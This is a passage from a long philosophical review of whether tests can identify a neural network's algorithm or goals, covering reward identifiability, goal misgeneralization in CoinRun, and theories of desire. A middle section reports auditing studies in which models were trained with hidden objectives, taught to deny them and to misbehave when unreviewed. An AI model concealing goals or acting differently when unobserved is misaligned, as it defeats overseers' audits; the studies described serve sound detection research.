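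In another test, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Probes applied before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and probes applied after layers with random weights still accounted for about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers, but most of the information was present before the first layer. A pragmatist who asks only whether an explanation predicts well needs comparisons like these to tell whether the explanation's success depends on the network.

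Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that pragmatists also need to say when a success should carry over to new conditions. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse requests, this supports a claim about the tested conditions, but it does not show that the layer is the model's mechanism for refusal or that the method will work against new attempts to bypass it. The paper compares researchers to someone with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. The person needs a magnet to tell them apart, and what researchers can learn about a network likewise depends on the ways they can interact with it.

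Constructive empiricism also applies less well to networks than to physics. Van Fraassen was cautious about believing in things too small or remote to observe, such as electrons. A network's algorithm is not an extra part that researchers' instruments have failed to detect, so someone who declines to believe in it needs a reason other than that it is unobservable.

### From "no test" to "no fact"

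Martin and Smith (1974) separate two claims that Quine's readers often conflate. The first is that the evidence can support several translations, because inferences from observation to theory involve guesswork. The second is that a translation is correct or incorrect only relative to a manual. A realist can accept the first claim, which is about knowledge, and reject the second, which is about what there is to know.

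George identifies the premise that takes Quine from the claim that two translation manuals are both adequate to the claim that there is no fact about which is right. Quine thinks that to say a foreign word refers to rabbits is only to say that an adequate manual pairs it with "rabbit". So if both manuals are adequate, no further fact could make one of them wrong. Fatherhood is different because it is a natural relation. The claim that a certain man is the father of a certain child is true or false even if no evidence survives. If reference were a hidden relation of this sort, a tie between manuals would not show that there was no fact about which was right.

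The corresponding premise for networks is that the claim "this network runs this algorithm" has no content beyond what interventions could show. If no intervention separates two explanations, this premise implies that no fact favours either one. Without the premise, it follows only that interventions cannot settle which is right.

It is not enough to assume instead that a network's algorithm depends entirely on its low-level facts. Both explanations fit all of those facts, but only in the sense that they agree with the results of interventions. A realist can accept that the low-level facts determine the algorithm and add that they do so partly by making some variables more natural than others. Such a realist agrees with Quine that there is no difference without a physical difference, but rejects the premise about what claims of implementation mean.

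The premise also requires more than the fact that mechanistic explanations are relative to an alignment map. Every explanation of a network needs a map, but exactly one map could still be right. George draws a similar distinction for language. Reference might be relative to a translation manual even if only one manual were adequate, so Quine needed a separate argument that there are several.

For translation, Quine accepted the premise that there are no facts beyond the evidence. He did not accept it for physics, where he thought a clear hypothesis about the hidden workings of nature is either true or false. The twentieth-century philosophers who believed that no theory has content beyond its testable predictions accepted the premise everywhere. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* notes that, if the premise is true, there is also no fact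 about which of two empirically equivalent theories of physics is right. Pluralists who say a network implements an algorithm whenever some map passes every test also accept a version of the premise, but they describe the result as several facts rather than none.

Realists about naturalness reject the premise that a claim about a network's algorithm means no more than interventions can show, and so do those who think that representation fixes computation. Constructive empiricists do not need the premise, since they hold that a theory can be true or false even if no observation could tell which, and only decline to believe it. Joshi and colleagues do not rely on the premise either, since they treat identifiability as a matter of what researchers can recover from the evidence, not of what exists.

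## Which rival goals can tests tell apart?

Researchers can state rival claims about a network's goals exactly by writing each goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state an agent can reach or every step it can take. An agent that pursues the goal chooses the actions that maximize its total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later.

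Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, but many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is epistemic, because observing the agent in another environment would resolve it, but the rest would remain whatever environment the agent was in.

### Ties that a new environment breaks

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a grid that always takes a shortest route to a square x. Its behaviour in this grid fits two accounts of what it finds rewarding. Either only x is rewarding, or the agent also gets a smaller reward from another square, y, and passes through it whenever a shortest route to x allows.

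An experimenter who can move the walls can learn more. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. If γ is 0.9 and the agent stays wherever it arrives, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ (about 48%) as much as x.

Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability and prove that an experimenter who can build any environment can remove it. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent takes the gamble when the chance of the best state is 70% but not when it is 60%, the state's reward lies between 60% and 70% of the way from the worst reward to the best.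 Further gambles narrow the range.

Real experimenters have less control, but being able to choose mazes still helps. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where the largest reward was 10, the best single-maze method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. Methods that used several mazes could rule out many of the rewards that a single maze left possible.

### Ties that no environment breaks

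Doubling every reward doubles the total for every course of action, so the best course stays the best. The same is true of multiplying by any other positive number. Adding 1 to the reward for every state also changes nothing if the agent acts forever, because it adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, to every total. (If the agent could end the task early, the extra reward would give it a reason not to.)

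Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They prove that rescaling and constant shifts are the only changes to rewards that no experiment can detect, provided rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches and the experimenter can vary everything else, including the discount. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore express the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh treat a reward of zero everywhere as a special case because it makes all actions equally good and so fits any behaviour.

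If rewards can depend on the whole step from one state to the next, a third change also escapes detection. Ng and colleagues described it in 1999 under the name of potential shaping. It starts with any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a course of n steps, most of the added terms cancel:

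$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right is zero if the task has ended, and shrinks towards zero if it goes on forever. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every course of action from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

For example, suppose an agent moves along a path from A to B to C, where the task ends. Let γ be 0.9, Φ(B) be 10 and Φ be 0 elsewhere. The reward for the step from A to B changes by 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9, and the reward for the step from B to C changes by 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second change is discounted by 0.9, so the discounted total from A changes by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

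An agent can't gain by staying at B to avoid the loss either. Each step there changes the reward by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and if the agent stays forever, these losses, discounted back to A, add up to 9 and cancel the bonus. The bonus never affects what the agent does, though someone who saw only the +9 might conclude that the agent wants to reach B.

This depends on the discount. If γ falls to 0.5 and the step rewards stay the same, the path's total changes by 9 − 0.5 × 10 = +4, and the agent may prefer this path to one that avoids B. Amin and Singh allow the experimenter to vary the discount, which is one reason general shaping is not on their list of undetectable changes.

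### When a tie is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) argues that ambiguity about the reward function is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result for that use. For example, a researcher who wants to know the agent's best route can ignore scale and shaping. Scale does matter to a researcher who plans to subtract a penalty of 10 for breaking things, because the penalty outweighs the reward for reaching the coin if that reward is 1, but not if it is 100.

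Reward functions that tie in one environment can differ in another. Suppose an action leads to state X half the time and to state Y half the time. One reward function gives 1 for either result, and another gives 10 for X and −8 for Y. Both average 1, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. In a new environment where the action always leads to Y, the action is worth 1 under the first function and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's results differ between two environments, reward functions that tie in the first can give the action any value in the second. Observing the agent in the new environment would help to break the tie, but people often want a reward function so that they can predict what an agent will do before anyone has seen it act there.

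Other kinds of data can reveal more than behaviour does. Suppose a person compares short fragments of behaviour and makes mistakes at a rate that depends in a known way on the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons would determine the reward for every possible step, including the +9 in the shaping example, because the person could compare the step from A to B with no step at all.

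*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies these ideas to language models. It infers a probability distribution over reward functions from examples of preferred and rejected outputs, and uses the distribution's spread to measure how many reward functions still fit. A wide spread alone does not show how much of the ambiguity more examples would remove.

### The coin at the end of the level

The game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand edge comes from a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, where the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin next to the end wall. The coin was the only source of reward. As *CoinRun* (2023) points out, a reward for getting the coin always equals a reward for reaching the right-hand end on such levels, so training could not favour one over the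 other.

Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by moving the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* describes a later experiment in which a trained agent did only 3.63% better than a script that moved or jumped to the right at random. The paper suggests that avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could account for the difference.

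A third goal, reaching the end wall, also fits the agent's behaviour in both the training levels and the levels with the moved coin. To test it, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right" over "reach the wall".

However, another part of the same system fitted the wall account better. During training, a component called the critic estimates future reward, and the component that chooses the moves learns from these estimates. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. A claim about the system's goal may therefore be true of one component but not another.

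Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. These results show how to prevent the ambiguity, but because they come from new agents with different training, they are not evidence about the original agent's goal.

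A test can also favor one of two tied goals even though neither fits all the results. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Reach yellow things" predicts this better than "reach lines", but neither predicts every run.

### A maximiser, a minimiser and a fixed policy

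Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. A person's planner includes all their biases and mistakes.

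Some planner can produce any given behaviour from any given reward function, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out a single reward function. The paper constructs three extreme pairs that fit any agent:

- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the agent in fact does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the one above.
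- The planner ignores rewards and follows a fixed policy, and the reward is always 0.

All three start from the agent's complete policy, so they predict the same behaviour in every situation, including those nobody has tried. Amin and Singh's gambles can't distinguish them. Those experiments reveal what an agent values only if it takes the option it values more, which the minimiser never does.

Preferring the simplest account does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Given any pair that fits the agent, a few extra instructions can compute the agent's policy and convert it into any of the three pairs above, so no other pair can be much simpler than these. Reversing the sign of both a planner and its reward function also adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity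 can't distinguish a plausible account of someone's goals from its opposite.

The paper also conjectures that any sensible account of a human being is more complicated than the extreme ones, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for wine, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions.

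### Editing a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann consider what an observer can learn from behaviour, but researchers can also intervene inside a network. Suppose an agent enters rooms that have a coin on one side and a gem on the other, and always goes to the coin. Three programs would produce this behaviour.

| Program | What it stores | Edit | Behaviour after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: go to the object with the higher value | Coin 1, gem 0 | Set coin to −1 | Goes to the gem in every room |
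| Minimiser: go to the object with the lower value | Coin −1, gem 0 | Set coin to 1 | Goes to the gem in every room |
| Fixed policy: look up the room | "Coin on left: go left" and "coin on right: go right" | Change the first entry to "go right" | Goes to the gem only when the coin is on the left |

The fixed policy differs from the other two because none of its entries affects both kinds of room. If a single edit redirects an agent in many different situations, a list of separate responses is a poor explanation of how it works. But editing can detect a stored goal only if many decisions depend on it, so this test wouldn't separate all of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs. Their maximiser has a separate reward for each action in each state, so changing one reward changes one response, as in the fixed policy.

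*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In a layer halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 grids of activations tracked the cheese's position. When Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, the network often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

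They also used interchange interventions, copying the 11 grids from one maze into another. This changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore probably also carry some other information that affects the route.

The network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others, so it did not have one simple goal. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 grids, so the network probably has other pathways that the researchers did not find.

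It is also unclear whether the researchers edited a goal or a belief. After the edit, the network may still have had the goal of reaching the cheese but had the wrong information about where it was. Or its goal may have been to reach whatever place the grids marked. Both accounts predict the new route. An edit that made the network look for a different kind of object would be better evidence of a stored goal.

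The maximiser and the minimiser are harder to tell apart than either is from the fixed policy. If they are two explanations of one network, they can assign opposite signs to the same neuron's activation. An edit that lowers the coin's value under one explanation then raises it under the other, and both predict that the agent will go to the gem. The same kind of tie remains between h2 and its negation in the XOR network. By Skalse and colleagues' standard, the tie is harmless for predicting what the network will do, but it does harm if someone extracts the reward function from the minimiser explanation and gives it to a system that maximises, because that system would avoid coins.

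### Looking for a planted objective

Nobody has a list of a language model's real goals to check an explanation against, so researchers have trained particular objectives into models and asked auditors to find them. Marks and colleagues organised a game of this kind in 2025. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to hide its biases. Three of the four teams of auditors found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

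Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either examples of it or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

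| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat only) | 35.5% |
| The model continues many texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The model continues answers that begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Researchers alter the activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. Tools that examined the models' activations helped less. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

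The method used to train the objective into a model affected the investigator's success as much as the tools did. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested for hidden behaviour by training models further. They built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers, and paired each with a control that lacked this hidden behaviour. Ten prompting attacks drew out the bad behaviour equally often from both groups. The researchers then trained all ten models on blatant examples of the behaviour, but allowed only 5% of the parameters to change. In every pair,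 the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly than the control. Allowing too many parameters to change removed the difference.

This method can tell apart two networks that behave alike in tests, but not two explanations of the same network. The auditor also has to suspect a particular behaviour before writing the examples. However, the method can also detect behaviours that nobody deliberately trained. In a version of the language model Qwen, it picked out one such behaviour, falsely claiming to have run code, which an earlier large-scale search had found.

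In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained fresh copies of the underlying model to imitate AuditBench models' answers to ordinary questions. The copies were more likely than the originals to reveal the hidden behaviour. An AI auditor given three answers from a copy identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the originals.

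### What planting does and does not establish

Researchers who plant a behaviour know what they tried to train, but the model may have learned something different. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their main models showed its planted behaviour more than the untrained model did. Before trying their method on smaller AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues used criteria fixed in advance to filter the models by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour. They then tested seven.

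Asking the model is not a reliable way to check. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind most of these experiments, is bad at reporting its own objectives both before and after such training. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the stronger training against confession left some models without access to their own hidden behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to encourage honesty, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and these false confessions misled the investigator.

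The original model may already have unwanted tendencies, so the planted objective may not be the only one. An auditor who reports one of those tendencies has found something real but fails the test. An auditor can also pass by noticing traces left by the planting. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed an implanted one, because of quirks in the training documents.

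Some audits also start with information about the objective they are meant to find. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, including the promotion of an imaginary dessert brand. A search of the models' activations ranked the matching feature first in all six runs. But the search compared text that expressed the objective with text that did not, so the topics to examine were known from the start.

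Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, so goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should also check whether planting a behaviour damages a model's general abilities. According to its comparison of earlier work, Marks and colleagues measured only how often the planted behaviour occurs, not general chat ability or how natural the activations remain.

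Finally, a planted behaviour need not be a goal. The model in the 2025 game may aim for high scores from reward models and add chocolate to recipes because it believes this will raise them. Or it may have a separate habit for each bias, like the fixed policy with its separate entries. *Diff Mining* reports some evidence from one of the biases that Marks and colleagues held out for testing, reward models' supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers. When the researchers compared the model's predictions on Spanish or multilingual text with those of a reference model, colour words stood out. This would fit a general aim of pleasing reward models, but a model that had only read about the bias might also favour those words. A more direct test would be to convince the model that reward models dislike chocolate. If it aims for high scores, it should stop adding chocolate, whereas a habit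 could continue.

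## Does a remaining tie mean there is no fact about what a network wants?

Two different explanations of a network can agree on every intervention and still give the network the same goal. Suppose an agent always goes to the side of a room that has a coin. One explanation uses the variable "the coin is on the left", and the agent goes left when this is true, while another uses "the coin is not on the left", and the agent goes left when this is false. No intervention can distinguish the two explanations, but under both, the agent's goal is to reach the coin.

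A claim about a network's goals is settled if it has the same truth value under every explanation in the tied set. It is open if it is true under some of them and false under others. If T is the tied set and G(e) is the truth value of the claim under explanation e, the claim is settled when

$$G(e) = G(e') \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in T$$

Some philosophers use a similar rule for vague words. A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line, but whether a man with thinning hair is bald depends on where we draw it.

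When two readings of a network are tied, some claims about the network can be settled while others stay open. Suppose a network has a coin neuron with an activation of 1 and a gem neuron with an activation of 0. The agent goes to whichever object has the more active neuron. On the maximiser reading, each object's value is its neuron's activation, and the agent seeks the higher value. On the minimiser reading, each object's value is that activation with its sign reversed, and the agent seeks the lower value.

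| Claim | Maximiser reading | Minimiser reading | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses coins over gems | True | True | Settled |
| One stored number for coins affects the choice in every room | True | True | Settled |
| Setting the coin neuron to −1 would send the agent to the gem | True | True | Settled |
| Coins have a higher stored value than gems | True | False | Open |

A claim is settled only if it holds under every tied explanation, so a single exception shows that it is open. Which explanations are tied depends on which ones researchers admit. In the game where the coin always lies at the right-hand edge, unrestricted alignment maps can match a suitable network to both "head for the coin" and "head for the edge", so the goal is open while both remain tied. Banning complicated maps might exclude one of these explanations, but that would settle the goal only if the ban were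 justified.

The share of tied explanations that include a goal also doesn't give the probability that the network has that goal. In Méloux and colleagues' small circuits, each combination of input values that never occurred doubled the number of gates that fitted. One account of a circuit can therefore have more versions than another just because it leaves more gates undetermined.

### One mechanism, several goals

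Researchers can also agree on the mechanism and disagree about the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Suppose that everything yellow in a network's training was cheese, and that every explanation in the tied set includes a unit that tracks yellow patches and steers towards them. If someone puts a yellow sponge in the maze, all sides predict that the network will go to it, but they disagree about whether it has found what it wanted or made a mistake. Rajcic and Søgaard take such cases to show that a goal need not be wholly encoded inside an agent, because the environment partly defines it.

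Dennett (1991) describes a similar disagreement in *Real Patterns*. Two people predict exactly the same behaviour from a machine but match it to different abstract computers. Both think it occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett holds that the question of which computer it really is has no answer.

Many other doubts about goals come only from missing evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. An experimenter can test this by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal. But any description of a goal leaves room for another such question, and Rajcic and Søgaard think that definitions precise enough to answer them all would be impractical outside toy examples. More experiments of this kind would not settle the dispute about the sponge,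 because both sides already agree on what the agent will do.

### Two scales for one temperature

Davidson thought that different accounts of a person's beliefs and desires were usually no more troubling than different temperature scales. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson points out that air can be at 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius without contradiction, and that this does not make temperature unreal. *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) quotes another of Davidson's examples. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do too. Multiplying the first set by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second, which preserves the order of the options and keeps the gaps between them equal. Rescaling a reward function and adding a constant has the same effect.

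A statement that is true on one scale and false on another, equally good scale is not a fact about the thing measured. Temperatures of 10°C and 20°C are 50°F and 68°F, so the second is "twice as hot" in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. In the same way, "the second option is worth twice as much as the first" is true if the two options are valued at 1 and 2, but not if they are valued at −17 and −2 on a different scale.

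We can treat the maximiser and minimiser readings as two scales of this kind. On the scale that Anders Celsius proposed in 1742, water boiled at 0 and froze at 100, so hotter things had lower numbers, but anyone who knows this can read the scale correctly. So on Davidson's view, the table's open claim, that coins have a higher stored value than gems, marks no real difference between the readings, because both describe an agent that prefers coins.

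Pietroski points out that there can be a fact about how hot the water is even though there is no fact about which temperature scale is correct. Likewise, if no fact favours one of two assignments of goals, there may still be a fact about what the network wants, which both assignments express.

This verdict holds only if the two assignments are notational variants, and one test for which they predict different results would show that they are not. The philosopher Rawling also notes that Davidson makes two claims about people, that many interpretations fit their behaviour and that observable behaviour entirely determines what they mean. Researchers who can look inside a network need not accept a claim like the second. The AND and XNOR explanations of the XOR network predicted the same behaviour in ordinary runs, but one of them was wrong. The comparison with temperature holds only for explanations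 that also predict the same results from interventions inside the network.

### Two patterns in one set of data

Dennett calls Davidson's analogy flawed, because two good accounts of someone's desires can disagree about what the person will do. His argument starts with a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If most of the dots form five black bars, a shorter description gives the bars and lists the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has found that description.

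By this standard, the same data can contain several real patterns. Jones and Brown can both get rich by betting on the next dot, though they rely on different patterns. Jones assumes simple bars and accepts frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only about 5% of the time, but has to work harder for each prediction.

Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. Suppose Brown and Jones have different accounts of what Ella wants, and each predicts 1,000 of her decisions. They are both right in 850 cases and both wrong in 50. They disagree in the other 100, and each is right in half of those. If nothing indicates in advance who will be right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact makes one account the true one, even if they disagree about something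 as grave as whether Ella will take her own life. But he thinks an account is wrong if it survives only through more and more far-fetched excuses for its failures.

Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers never disagree about whether water will freeze, so this indeterminacy is more radical than Davidson's. It also differs from a residual tie, because ordinary observations do distinguish Brown's predictions from Jones's. Those observations still don't determine which account to choose, because both men expect to be wrong sometimes.

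Mini and colleagues' maze network, which went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, is a rough illustration. Recording each choice takes 1 bit without a rule, about 0.86 bits if we always guess the cheese, and about 0.67 bits with the more accurate rule based on three distances. These figures exclude the bits needed to state each rule. With enough mazes, both patterns are real in Dennett's sense, and which one is preferable depends on how much accuracy matters.

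Networks are more open to inspection than Ella is. Dennett's own example of a fully visible system is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every future state. In principle, a huge arrangement of cells could play chess, and an observer who realised this could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Similarly, anyone with a neural network's weights and input can calculate its output, given enough time. Dennett accepts that a close enough look at Ella just before a decision would show who was going to be right, but this would mean describing the mechanism instead of her desires. On his view, then, the question of which shorthand captures the network's real goals has no answer, even though the question of what the network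 will do has one.

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, doubts that anyone can divide the infinitely many patterns in a set of data into those that correspond to structures in the world and those that do not. If McAllister is right, an account of a network's goals could pass Dennett's test without corresponding to anything in the network. An account would be evidence against Dennett's verdict in a particular case if it kept predicting correctly where rival accounts disagree, or if all its failures turned out to have an identifiable source of interference.

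### A goal stored inside the network

Realists about representation hold that a network has a goal only if some internal state represents that goal and drives behaviour. Dennett attributes a strong version of this view to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In this version, the pattern we see in people's behaviour must also exist in the brain, in a purer form, and exceptions to the pattern come from interference between the brain and behaviour.

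Behaviour alone cannot establish this. Dennett made one set of pictures by printing perfect bars and then adding noise. He made another by scattering dots around five centres and repeatedly recolouring small groups of neighbouring dots to match their majority, which sharpened the clusters into bars. The results look much alike, although the second process never contained a perfect set of bars. It is hard to find out which kind of process is at work in a person, but in a network researchers can look for a stored goal and edit it.

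Language agents, programs that give a language model a written memory, are the easiest case. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory that begins "You desire that". In one of the paper's examples, an agent spends the day arranging a Valentine's Day party, and without that goal little would connect its many conversations. Deleting the stored sentence would test whether it is responsible for the preparations, since they should then stop. If they do, realists can agree with dispositionalists, who identify a desire with a tendency to act in ways that would fulfil it.

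A bare language model has no such sentence for us to read. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look instead at its internal representations and its dispositions to act. They think access to the internals compensates for having less behavioural evidence about language models than about people.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that current methods are too fragile for this purpose. Researchers have used probes to read the board state from a network trained on Othello moves, but the results depended heavily on whether they labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between these labels, so a change of notation affected what researchers seemed to find.

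The same paper points out that probes cannot yet distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial. Telling these apart requires varying the evidence and the practical stakes and observing the effects. For desires, the paper cites a list of eight typical signs, including tendencies to act to bring about the desired thing, to attend to reasons for having it, and to notice information that bears on it. Friedman and Duede suspect that even perfect access to a network's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to find out whether these signs are present, and they recommend testing behaviour across many contexts. Realists can accept this advice because, on their view, what a state does is part of what makes it a desire, and only varied tests reveal what it does.

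Rajcic and Søgaard use an experiment to argue against the realist picture. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature in the weights, because a network can realise the same goal in too many ways. This is weak evidence, because some changes to a network's weights, such as reordering neurons, don't change the function it computes but could hide a signature from the classifier. Running each network on labelled examples of both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

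If editing one state changed what the agent pursues in many situations, that would support realism about what it wants. But explanations that predict the same result for every intervention also predict the same result for this edit, so the result can't favour one over another. A realist who still thinks that only one of them is right has to appeal to something else, such as the naturalness of its variables.

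### What does a chatbot want?

Interpretationists hold that a system has a desire if the best way of making sense of its behaviour includes that desire. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that this requires only patterns in the system's overall behaviour, not any particular internal state.

On this view, a remaining tie between mechanisms can never leave a network's goal unsettled. The tied explanations predict the same output for every input, so any desires that make sense of the outputs under one explanation make equally good sense of them under the others. A goal can be unsettled only because two interpretations of the network's behaviour are equally good.

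Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to ChatGPT. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein says that, on their view, each conversation with a model is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks it a mistake to look for one set of beliefs and desires that belongs to the model as a whole. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also links the agents people talk with to the memory of a conversation, but he speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whether or not the desire is genuine.

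This removes some apparent ties. If a model flatters one user and contradicts another, "it wants to please people" and "it wants to correct people" seem to conflict, but each may be true of a different conversation. Researchers can check whether a goal reappears when they start an empty conversation. If a harmful tendency reappears every time, it matters little for safety whether one lasting agent has it or a new agent acquires it in each conversation.

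*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Dennett's approach into a formal measure. A system is directed towards a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising for that goal predicts its decisions. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest for seeking cheese, and a mouse that always makes the single best move scores highest.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every move is then equally good for reaching the black hole, so a mouse that seeks it behaves no differently from one that wanders. The measure gives a score of zero to any goal that a system cannot affect, which may deal with this case, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the score depends on how we model the mouse's influence. If there is a second mouse, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing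 its rival or may just be bad at following a smell. To tell which, each mouse's model has to include the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A score does depend on the framework, as a temperature reading depends on a scale, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Once researchers have chosen the candidate goals, the environment and the measure, the system's behaviour determines the score. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that such measures can be useful, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

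### The dispute over goal realism

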